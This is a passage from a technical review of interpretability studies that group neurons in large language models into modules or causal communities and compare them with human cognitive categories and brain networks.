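IterD had the highest $\mathcal{L}$ in all 12 combinations of model and number of modules. This is weak evidence that its modules are better, because it is the only method that optimizes $\mathcal{L}$. Its lead over K-means in the table comes mostly from balance, which is 74% higher, while activation modularity is only 10% higher. Its lead over spectral co-clustering comes mainly from activation modularity.

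### How much of the separation the method imposes

Yu and colleagues' method assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so the modules, which they describe as "decoupled", cannot overlap. A neuron that is almost equally active on code and mathematics must go to one or the other, and the final division does not record its second role. The team presents this rule as a simplification that captures each neuron's primary function. Because the method forbids overlap, it cannot show that the model has none, and earlier studies had found overlapping sets of neurons for different functions.

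The modules' similar sizes also follow from the method. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 18,944 hidden neurons each, or 530,432 in total. With 7,000 texts, ten modules of equal size would have a balance score of 37.1 million. IterD reached 35.9 million, about 97% of the maximum.

The pressure towards equal sizes is strong enough to put a neuron in a module where its average z-score is lower. Suppose one of the ten modules has 10% more neurons than average and another has 10% fewer, with equal numbers of texts. Moving a neuron from the larger module to the smaller one then raises $\mathcal{L}$ even if the neuron's average z-score is up to about 0.29 lower there. This is a large drop, since the average within modules is only 0.70.

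The choice of texts also helps the modules appear separate. The team kept only texts that belonged to exactly one of the seven categories. This rule would have excluded a mathematics problem to be solved by writing a program, which is the kind of text where modules for mathematics and code would be most likely to be active together.

As further evidence of separation, Yu and colleagues show a heatmap of each module's average activity on each group of texts. Values are high where module and texts match and low elsewhere, and the authors interpret this as minimal interaction between different modules. Some of this pattern is inevitable, because each neuron's z-scores average zero over all the texts. If a neuron averages 0.70 on its own tenth of the texts, it must average about −0.08 on the other nine-tenths. The heatmap also records only activity, so it cannot show whether one module sends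 information to another.

Many neurons do respond differently to different kinds of text. If the z-scores were independent random noise, assigning each neuron to its best group of texts would give an activation modularity of about 0.06, far below 0.70. It remains uncertain whether the neurons fall into ten natural groups. Comparing values of the objective $\mathcal{L}$ cannot show how many modules to use, because the highest possible balance score shrinks with the square of the number of modules. In Qwen2.5-7B, $\mathcal{L}$ fell from 64.6 million with five modules to 9.0 million with twenty.

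### Predicting the kind of text

The category test is more independent, because IterD does not use the labels. For each text, Yu and colleagues averaged the activity of the neurons in each module, then trained a linear classifier to predict the text's category from these averages. Guessing would be right 14% of the time. On the held-out texts, IterD's modules gave the highest accuracy for all three models, all four module counts and both types of classifier.

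The margins were often small. IterD beat the next best method by 2 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B with ten modules, and by 0.2 points in the smallest model with five modules. With 1,400 test texts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The test also gives reason to doubt the objective, because spectral co-clustering had the second-highest $\mathcal{L}$ in the table but predicted categories less accurately than K-means, mini-batch K-means and agglomerative clustering, which all had lower $\mathcal{L}$.

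Predicting a text's category may not require modules. *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024), the source of Yu and colleagues' seven categories, scored single neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. A neuron scores 1 for a category if ranking the texts by its activity puts every text in that category first, while a random ranking scores about 0.14. For coding, mathematics and translation, most layers contained a neuron that scored above 0.8. A few well-chosen neurons might therefore classify the texts about as well as ten modules of roughly 53,000 neurons each. Yu and colleagues did not compare their modules with single neurons or with random groups.

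They also named the modules by showing a language model the texts on which each was most active. With five modules, the descriptions were role-play instructions, short direct queries, non-English text, creative writing and programming problems. Short queries may form a group simply because they are short, because activity at the first token is often unusual and this token has more weight in an average over a short text. Neurons associated with information retrieval and direct queries were concentrated in layers 1 and 2. The team takes this as a sign that such tasks need only simple processing, but text length could be the reason instead.

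Yu and colleagues did not ablate any modules, but they could have used a test like the one in *Configurable Foundation Models*. For each category, that paper set the 5% of neurons with the highest scores to zero and measured the increase in perplexity on all seven kinds of text. Perplexity generally rose most on the matching category, which is better evidence of specialization than activity alone. But removing the knowledge neurons in Llama, or the translation neurons in Mistral, harmed performance on every category. The paper suggests that these sets included neurons active on most inputs.

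### Linking neurons by their effect

Shilov and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, start from each neuron's effect on a prediction. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last token of each prompt, they took the model's most probable next token and calculated an attribution for every hidden neuron:

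$$a_i = |h_i\, g_i|, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, $p$ is the probability of the predicted token, and the derivative $g_i$ is the rate at which the log-probability changes with the neuron's activity. The product $h_i g_i$, called the attribution, estimates how much the log-probability would change if the activity dropped to zero. A neuron with an activity of 10 and a derivative of 0.01 has an attribution of 0.1. A neuron with an activity of 2 and a derivative of 0.5 has an attribution of 1, so its estimated effect is ten times as large even though it is less active.

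This is a linear estimate of a nonlinear function, so the team checked it against neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had linked to arithmetic. The 40 neurons with the highest average attribution, out of 14,336 in the layer, included 17 of the 28 known neurons for plain addition and 14 of the 15 for calculations with weekdays.

For each prompt, the team kept the five neurons with the highest attribution in each of the first 30 layers, which gave 150 neurons and 11,175 pairs. They left out the last two layers, where attribution was less concentrated in a few neurons. For each pair, they then counted the prompts for which they had kept both neurons.

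To correct for how often each neuron was selected, the team converted each count to a z-score. If neuron $i$ is selected on a share $f_i$ of $N$ prompts, and the pair coincides $c_{ij}$ times, the usual form for rare events is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} - N f_i f_j}{\sqrt{N f_i f_j}} \approx \sqrt{N}\; r_{ij}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two neurons' selections, counting each prompt as 1 if it selected the neuron and 0 if not. Suppose two neurons are each selected on 1% of ten million prompts. They should coincide about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. The team required a z-score of at least 8, so this pair would need about 1,250 coincidences. They also required at least five coincidences, which excludes pairs of very rare neurons that met once or twice.

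The approximation on the right shows that this graph is close to the correlation graphs of the other studies, but it measures functional connectivity from the neurons' importance instead of their activity. With $N$ at ten million, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 3,160, so a z-score of 8 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.0025, though the search for communities is much stricter.

For that search, the team used the Leiden method of Traag and colleagues with the Constant Potts Model. The edges carry z-scores, so the resolution parameter $\gamma$ acts as a threshold on the average z-score between parts of a community. The six values of $\gamma$, from 32 to 1,024, correspond to correlations of roughly 0.01 to 0.32. *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* (Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov, 2011) showed that the size of the rest of the graph affects whether two groups merge when one maximizes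 modularity, but not when one uses this model. This matters for finding groups of fewer than ten neurons among 430,080.

Shilov and colleagues pooled the communities from all six resolutions and kept those with up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were selected on more than 20% of prompts.

### Necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity

The communities are still only candidates, because neurons that matter on the same prompts may not work together. The team tested them on another ten million prompts. Each test sets some hidden neurons to zero at the last token and measures the KL divergence between the original prediction and the new one. A community can pass in all of its layers or only some.

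| Test | Set to zero in the chosen layers | Required divergence | Median in the "an" example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Layer necessity | Everything except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |

If the model were certain of the next token, a divergence at the 0.7 threshold would mean that the token's probability had fallen to about 50%, and one at the 0.2 threshold that it had fallen to about 82%.

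Layer necessity guards against trivial successes. If a layer's MLP hardly affects a prediction, any few neurons would seem sufficient, because removing the rest changes little. The test also keeps the always-on neurons, so a community gets no credit for what those neurons can do alone.

These tests require a group to be both necessary and sufficient for the same prediction, which the lesion experiments of Liu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues did not. The tests cover only the chosen layers, so a sufficient community preserves the prediction with every attention head and all the other MLP layers still working normally.

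### Six neurons for "an"

The team's main example is the community that favours vowel-initial words after "an". It passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". To measure how often the community matters when a prompt ends in "an", the team drew another 8,000 such prompts, whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. They focused on six of its neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

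For example, removing the six neurons changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". The team then kept these six neurons and four always-on neurons, and removed the rest of the 86,016 hidden neurons in the six layers. The median divergence was only 0.053.

Removing only the six neurons had a larger effect than removing nearly everything in those layers (4.99 against 3.15), so the other neurons seem to push the prediction further from the original when the six are absent. Removing the six made little difference on a few prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an example", where other parts of the model presumably supply the word.

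To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of them on 100 prompts where the community had passed. Each time, they kept the always-on neurons and removed the rest of the six MLP layers.

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
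| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest by itself, but removing it has almost no effect as long as the other five remain. The neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace each other, which the team calls "redundant voting".

Suppose, for example, that each of six neurons adds 2 to the log-odds that the next word begins with a vowel, and that the log-odds are 0 without them. One neuron raises the probability from 50% to 88%. Five raise it to 99.995%, so adding the sixth barely changes it. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would therefore conclude that none of them mattered.

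Neurons that can replace each other may all be responding to the same word, "an", which would mean the community is reinforcing one piece of information instead of integrating several. Other communities are less redundant. One group of seven neurons copies names from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the group's mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. This neuron is indispensable to the group, but the experiment does not show whether it combines information from the others.

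### How many predictions the communities explain

At least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", meaning only that a small group of neurons accounts for what the MLP contributes in the tested layers. The share fell to 8.7% when a single community had to pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3% when it had to pass in at least twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons passed in at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

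Pooling the resolutions increased coverage considerably. The best single value of $\gamma$ covered 5.7%, while pooling 14 values covered 10.4%, only slightly more than pooling the six values.

Some communities would pass by luck. To measure how many, the team swapped neurons between communities within each layer, which preserves each community's size and layers and how often each neuron appears. In an experiment that used one million prompts for discovery, the shuffled communities covered 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. Some shuffled communities probably passed because they contained one neuron that was decisive by itself. Shuffling is a much stronger baseline than choosing six random neurons, because it uses neurons that the method had already identified as influential.

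In the same experiment, the team rebuilt the communities with other ways of selecting the top five neurons in each layer:

| How neurons were selected | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activity times gradient (the main method) | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activity times the size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activity alone | 2.72% |
| Activity as a z-score | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities from the main method | 2.91% |

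Communities based on activity alone did slightly worse than the shuffled ones. The shuffled communities had an advantage because their neurons were chosen for their effect on the prediction. Even so, joint activity seems to be a poor guide to which small groups of neurons control a prediction.

This does not directly test the modules of Yu and colleagues, which contain tens of thousands of neurons and come from averages over whole texts. Activity is still informative. *Configurable Foundation Models* found that setting the least active 70% of neurons to zero at each token hardly affected performance. Inactive neurons can usually be ignored, but we cannot tell from activity levels which of the active neurons matter for a particular word.

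### What the communities do

Shilov and colleagues used a language model to classify the 5,281 communities that explained at least ten prompts at $\gamma = 256$:

| Behaviour | Share of explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing parts of words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
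| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

A typical phrase community promotes "each" when the next words should be "each other". Token suppression communities lower the probability of a word that the model would otherwise overuse. In one case, removing two neurons in layer 29 raised the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 21% to 74%. Formatting communities close brackets and complete HTML tags. Computational communities are rarer but can be quite general. One group of 42 neurons contributes to multiplication, division and converting kilometres to miles. The team warns that the automatic labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

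Topics, the category most like the modules of Yu and colleagues, account for only 3% of the explained prompts. The difference comes partly from the methods. Averaging over a whole text hides activity at single words, leaving mostly the subject, language or style. Looking only at the last token makes it easier to find neurons that promote one particular word over another. Both kinds of group could exist in one model, and neither study shows that its division is the natural one.

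### Limits of the causal tests

The method found no explanation for nine in ten prompts. These prompts may depend on computations spread over many neurons, or the method may have missed the relevant group. Shilov and colleagues found that the communities were sensitive to the texts used to build the graph. They had added about half a million prompts on behaviours known to involve few neurons, including grammar, code and quiz questions. At each resolution, Leiden puts every neuron in only one community, which can separate neurons that work together when one of them has several roles. Pooling the resolutions allows some overlap, but otherwise the method of Yu and colleagues has the same restriction.

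Zero-ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's importance. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, mainly replaced neurons with their average activity instead. They studied whether Llama-3.1-8B chooses the verb form that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". Their measure $m$ is how strongly the model favours the correct form over the wrong one. For a set of neurons $C$, they calculated

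$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the value for the intact model, $m(C)$ the value when only $C$ keeps its normal activity, and $m(\varnothing)$ the value when no neuron does. A score of 1 means that $C$ is enough to reproduce the model's preference. The same formula with $C$ replaced by all the other neurons gives a score called completeness, which should be 0 if nothing outside $C$ can do the job. About 200 hidden neurons came close to both ideals.

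This supports the view that small groups can control some behaviours even without zero-ablation, although Arora and colleagues chose the behaviour in advance. Their results also favour hidden neurons as the unit of analysis. With an earlier attribution method, they needed about 100 times fewer hidden neurons than residual coordinates taken from the MLP outputs, the kind of unit that Liu and colleagues grouped into networks.

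The restriction to the last token matters most for integration. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at those tokens' positions, and attention heads then bring the results to the equals sign, where other neurons add them. Shilov and colleagues' method can find the neurons at the equals sign, but it cannot link them to the neurons that supplied the numbers.

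## Whether the modules match human cognitive categories

Yu et al. and Shilov et al. grouped neurons without specifying which abilities to look for. Two other teams asked whether a model's internal organization follows the categories scientists use for human abilities, such as language and social reasoning, and reached opposite conclusions. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found no match. Han, Andreas et al. (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, concluded that language models develop the same modular organization as the human brain.

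### The adjusted Rand index

Both teams used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two divisions of the same items agree. Suppose A, B and C are arithmetic tasks and D, E and F are grammar tasks, and an algorithm divides them into {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. The two divisions agree on a pair of tasks if the pair is together in both or apart in both. Of the 15 pairs, 4 are together in both (A–B and the three pairs among D, E and F) and 6 are apart in both (A or B paired with D, E or F). The plain Rand index is therefore 10/15, or 0.67.

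Some agreement occurs by chance. If one shuffled the tasks at random between groups of the same sizes, the Rand index would average 0.51. The adjusted version subtracts this expected value:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\mathrm{RI} - E[\mathrm{RI}]}{1 - E[\mathrm{RI}]} = \frac{0.667 - 0.507}{1 - 0.507} \approx 0.32$$

Identical divisions score 1, random ones average 0, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

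### Linking skills to blocks of weights

Bhandari and colleagues took 53 skills from the psychological literature and sorted them into four categories: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. They then took up to 100 questions from each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and asked GPT-3.5 which skills each question requires.

The study covered Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters. Its "modules" are whole weight matrices, four for attention and three for the MLP in each layer. Each attention matrix has about 17 million weights.

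The team built the edges in three steps. For each dataset, they first estimated how much the model's error would change without each weight, and pruned the least important weights. The edge between dataset $j$ and module $k$ is

$$B_{jk} = (1 - |\Delta \mathrm{acc}_j|) \times \text{share of module } k\text{'s weights that remain}$$

where $\Delta \mathrm{acc}_j$ is the change in accuracy after pruning. If accuracy changes by 10 percentage points and a module keeps 75% of its weights, the edge is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675.

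The second step links skills to modules. If 80 questions in this dataset require reasoning, the dataset adds 80 × 0.675 = 54 to the weight of the edge between reasoning and the module. The third step links two modules by multiplying their edge weights for each skill and adding up the products. The team linked pairs of skills in the same way, through the modules they share.

A strong edge between two modules means that both keep many weights on datasets that GPT-3.5 labelled with the same skills. The edge does not measure co-activation, because no step checks whether the two modules are active at the same time or on the same text.

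All the quantities are positive, so nearly every pair of modules gets an edge. If each module kept the same share of its weights on every dataset, the strength of an edge would depend only on the two modules' shares. Modularity subtracts the edge strength expected from the nodes' total connections, so Louvain would find no communities. Any real communities must therefore come from differences between datasets in the share of its weights each module keeps. The team also thinned the graph with a partly random method and ran Louvain 100 times on the module graph to get more stable communities.

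### No match with the four categories

The adjusted Rand index between the communities of skills and the four categories ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08 across all three models and all levels of pruning. The communities of modules had significantly different mixes of skills, so the graph had some structure, but that structure did not follow the categories.

The low scores may reflect the labels more than the models. Two skills that GPT-3.5 assigns to the same questions get a strong edge whatever the model does, because they inherit the same datasets and therefore the same modules. A written exam question often requires comprehension, working memory and reasoning together, and these belong to three different categories. Other skills, such as echoic memory (brief memory for sounds), are hardly relevant to a written question. Grouping the skills from GPT-3.5's labels alone would test this explanation.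 If the index were just as low, the low scores would not be evidence about Llama.

Bhandari and colleagues also calculated participation coefficients, which were between 0.6 and 1.0 for most modules, and interpreted them as a sign of strong communication between communities. However, in a graph with five communities of equal size and equally strong edges between all modules, every module would score about 0.8. One would therefore expect high participation from a dense graph with little structure.

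The researchers looked for hubs by comparing each module's degree with its community's average. The z-scores ranged from about −3 to 3 with one pruning method and from −4 to 3 with another. A few values near 3 are unsurprising among a couple of hundred modules.

### Fine-tuning one community

If a community specializes in certain skills, training it on those skills might work better than training other parts of the model. Bhandari and colleagues matched each community with datasets that required a similar mix of skills, then fine-tuned (further trained) only the community's weights on those datasets. For comparison, they also fine-tuned an equally large random set of modules, and all the modules together.

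Training all the modules gave the highest accuracy in all three models. Training the matching community changed its weights the most but did not produce significantly different accuracy from training a random set. The team concluded that the models' knowledge is distributed rather than strictly modular.

The random sets were chosen within narrow limits, though, since each module in a community had a counterpart of the same type only one or two layers away. Neighbouring layers may have similar functions, in which case a community and its random set would be nearly equivalent. Modules from more distant layers would be a better control.

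Fine-tuning shows where a model can learn, which may not be where its existing abilities are. A change in one layer affects all later layers through the residual stream, so many different sets of modules might be able to learn the same task. Ablating a community and measuring which skills get worse would test specialization more directly.

### The comparison with birds and small mammals

Bhandari and colleagues distinguish three kinds of nervous system. In the octopus, parts of the nervous system work largely independently. The human brain has specialized regions with a few connections between them. Birds and small mammals have specialized modules that depend heavily on communication across the whole brain. They suggest that language models partly resemble the bird and small-mammal kind.

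They did not analyse any brain data. For birds and small mammals, they rely on earlier literature, including Murray Shanahan's paper on the connective core. In the models, they found that training a matching community had no advantage and that modules had edges to many communities, but a network with no specialization could produce both results. Like Deng and Jin's comparison with the cortex, theirs remains an analogy until someone computes the same measures on real brain graphs, in this case from birds, small mammals and humans.

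### From activity contrasts to minimal pairs

Han and colleagues looked for specialization in single neurons. The main precursor to their work, *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the localizer from brain research, a method that compares activity in two conditions that differ in the ability of interest. That study gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the 1% of residual coordinates that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the made-up words. Removing these coordinates impaired language in all ten models tested this way.

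Results for other abilities were mixed. Contrasting hard with easy arithmetic identified units with the expected effect in three of ten models, and contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs did so in four.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated these two contrasts in 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, some of which also process images. Removing the selected units did not do significantly more damage than removing random units or the least active ones. Removing the units selected for arithmetic even impaired reasoning about beliefs more than removing the units selected for beliefs did.

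The language result is also open to doubt. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that selecting units by a contrast in activity can easily pick out outliers, whose removal can harm almost any ability. The damage in *The LLM Language Network* was general. With the selected units removed, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

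Han and colleagues instead used minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" requires "are", while "The key on the table" requires "is". One arithmetic pair is 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. In a social pair, Ali goes to the gym every day in one version and to the library in the other, and the model has to infer what Ali wants.

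For each pair, they estimated every hidden neuron's contribution by attribution patching:

$$a_i = (z_i - z_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on the original problem, $z_i'$ is its activity on the alternative, and $m$ measures how strongly the model favours the original answer over the alternative. The result estimates how much $m$ would fall if $z_i$ were replaced with $z_i'$. Like Shilov and colleagues' attribution, it is only a linear estimate, but it meant the team didn't have to test millions of neurons separately.

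Suppose one neuron's activity is 5 on the original and 4.8 on the alternative, another's is 2 on the original and 0.5 on the alternative, and the derivative is 1 for both. Their attributions are 0.2 and 1.5. Shilov and colleagues' formula compares a neuron's activity with zero, so it would give 5 and 2, reversing the order. Comparing a minimal pair largely cancels out whatever both versions require, such as reading English or recognizing a subtraction problem.

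### Overlap and ablation in 46 tasks

Han and colleagues applied this to 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They assigned each task to one of four domains, based on the human brain network thought to support it. The domains are language, physical reasoning, social reasoning and formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic and computer code. Formal reasoning corresponds to the "multiple demand" network, which is active in many kinds of difficult task.

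For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution at the last token before the answer. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the share of their combined neurons that were in both sets. This averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. They then grouped the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels, and the adjusted Rand index between these groups and the four domains was 0.78.

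To test for causal effects, researchers ablated the top neurons for one task while the model did another, replacing their activity with the values from the alternative version of the second task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when both tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were not.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop on other domains |
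|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language neurons matter for grammar and hardly at all for arithmetic, and the reverse is true of formal reasoning neurons. Liu and colleagues' experiments did not show this kind of double dissociation. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy drops was not statistically significant.

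The averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. Many of these tasks are close variants, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. If each domain had equal weight, the average within-domain drop would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

The domains are also less separate than the word "module" suggests. In Qwen2.5-32B, each task's set contains about 1,770 top neurons. An overlap of 12.9% between two tasks in the same domain would mean that they share about 400 neurons, less than a quarter of each set. An overlap of 3.0% between tasks in different domains would mean about 100 shared neurons, whereas two random sets would share about two.

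The size of the accuracy drops depends on the kind of ablation, because values from the alternative problem push the model towards the wrong answer. When the team instead replaced each neuron's activity with its average in Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The drops were still larger within domains than across them, but the model could often answer correctly without the neurons' information, perhaps because other neurons also carried it.

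### How well the controls work

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but fails at almost all the others. The overlap was still higher within domains than across them, but the effect was much weaker than in the large models and mostly disappeared without the language tasks. They conclude that the modular structure depends on a model's ability to solve the problems, and does not simply come from the data or the method.

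This is a useful control, but GPT-2 is about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models. It has 36,864 hidden neurons, so the top 0.1% is only 37 neurons per task, and a few shared neurons can change the overlap considerably. Testing models of intermediate ability, or one large model at several stages of training, would show more clearly whether the structure appears as performance improves.

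As another control, the team tested whether tasks in the same domain share neurons only because their prompts have similar meanings. They grouped the tasks by four measures of prompt similarity. Grouping by SBERT, a sentence-comparison model, worked best, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the score for grouping by neuron overlap. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than their SBERT similarity predicted, but only by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the simpler measures. Similar meaning therefore seems to explain a good part of the pattern, though not all of it.

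These measures compared the prompts but not the answers. The analysis uses the last token before the answer, where many neurons promote particular words, as in Shilov and colleagues' communities. All the arithmetic tasks and many of the code tasks require a number, while the physical tasks often require a word such as "floats" or "breaks". Some of the shared neurons may therefore select a type of answer rather than carry out a type of reasoning. Using the same answer format in every domain, such as the letters A and B, would help distinguish the two.

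The choice of the top 0.1% also matters:

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The difference was significant at every threshold but became much smaller as the sets grew. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but this explains only a small part of the drop, since two random sets of 5% would overlap by about 2.6%. The strongest neurons are quite specific to a domain, while the many weaker ones are mostly not.

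### What an index of 0.78 leaves open

The team set the clustering algorithm to produce four groups, the same number as the domains, so the result does not show that the tasks naturally form four groups. The index also does not show which domains the algorithm separated. If it had put all the physical and social tasks into one group and left a single formal task by itself, the index would still have been 0.78. The higher overlap within each domain is better evidence for a distinction between physical and social reasoning.

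The tasks are another limitation. Han and colleagues chose examples that each fit one domain, and acknowledge that researchers have not tested many of them in human brains. The formal tasks also leave out the demanding tests of memory and attention that engage the multiple demand network. A difficult memory task should share neurons with arithmetic if a model is organized like the brain, but might share few if it is organized by subject matter. The current tasks cannot distinguish these possibilities.

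Han and colleagues compare their result to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats. If two very different processes lead to the same organization, that organization is probably useful for intelligence in general. Training a language model does not penalize active neurons, so saving energy can't be the reason for this organization. They suggest instead that using separate neurons keeps different computations from interfering with each other. But human brains and language models are not fully independent cases, because language models learn from text that people wrote. Arithmetic and gossip use different words and usually appear in different documents, which could be enough to produce separate groups of neurons.

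### Why the two studies disagree

| | Bhandari and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three, about 7 billion parameters | Six, 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Units | Whole weight matrices | Single hidden neurons |
| Measure of importance | Share of weights left after pruning | Attribution patching on minimal pairs |
| Items grouped | 53 skills | 46 tasks |
| Source of categories | Psychological literature | Human brain networks |
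| Adjusted Rand index | About −0.05 to 0.08 | 0.78 |

The size of the units analyzed could explain much of the disagreement. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, with language neurons also common in early ones. A whole weight matrix in one of these shared layers would contribute to every domain, so an analysis of matrices could miss a real separation between the domains' neurons.

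The results also depend on how importance is measured. Pruning keeps the weights that a model needs for a whole dataset, including those for reading the question, whereas minimal pairs isolate one decision. Even two methods for scoring neurons can give different results. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), ablating the neurons that seemed most important for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models. Ablating the neurons for English did not reliably show the reverse, and this asymmetry flipped with another attribution method. But comparing activity can also work when the pairs are closely matched. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) compared grammatical sentences with matching ungrammatical ones and found units that several kinds of agreement share.

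Hanna and colleagues also used minimal pairs and attribution, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and their results depended on how they compared tasks. For each of ten tasks, they found a circuit, a small part of the model that can do most of the task by itself. The median overlap between circuits was 15% for two language tasks and 11% for a language task and a task involving reasoning or facts, a small difference that gives little sign of a language module. They then tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another, on a scale where 1 means as well as the whole model. The median score was 0.11 between language tasks and 0.14 between the other tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 when the circuit came from one group and the task from the other. A few important connections may be specific to language while most are not, which would fit Han and colleagues' finding that their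 effect shrinks with larger sets.

The GPT-2 comparison suggests that stronger models may be more modular, but strength does not guarantee a positive result. Jamaa and colleagues found no reliable specialization in four of the six models that Han and colleagues studied.

Finally, the categories differ. A single exam question can require skills from all four of Bhandari and colleagues' categories, whereas Han and colleagues designed each task to represent one domain. To find out which differences matter, one could run Han and colleagues' tasks on Llama 2 and add up the attributions within each MLP matrix. If the domains separated by neuron but not by matrix, unit size would be the main reason for the disagreement. If they did not separate even by neuron, the model's strength would be a more likely explanation.

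## Matching groups of model units to human brain scans

Han and colleagues took their four domains from research on human brain networks but did not compare the models with brain recordings. Two other studies each made this comparison by grouping model units and using the groups' activity to predict the fMRI signals of people listening to a story that was also given to the model.

### How an encoding model works

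Such a prediction uses an encoding model, which is a separate regression for every voxel or brain region. If $y_v(t)$ is the signal in voxel $v$ at time $t$ and $x_k(t)$ is the activity of model feature $k$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_k w_{vk}\,x_k(t)$$

After aligning the story with the brain images, researchers fit the weights $w_{vk}$ to one part of the recording and use them to predict another part. The usual score is the correlation between the predicted and measured signals.

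Testing on held-out data is essential because a regression with more features than responses can fit its training data perfectly, even if they are pure noise. One layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 residual coordinates, while a typical experiment has a few hundred brain responses. Most researchers also use ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_k w_{vk}^2$ to the error to keep the weights small.

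Brain signals are noisy, so many studies divide the correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used a ceiling of 0.32, so a correlation of 0.16 would become a "brain score" of 0.5.

### From 64 activity patterns to brain networks

Sun and colleagues used recordings of 59 people who had listened to the same story. They first summarized each model's units by 64 patterns over time, using sparse dictionary learning:

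$$\min_{D,A}\;\lVert X - DA\rVert_2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

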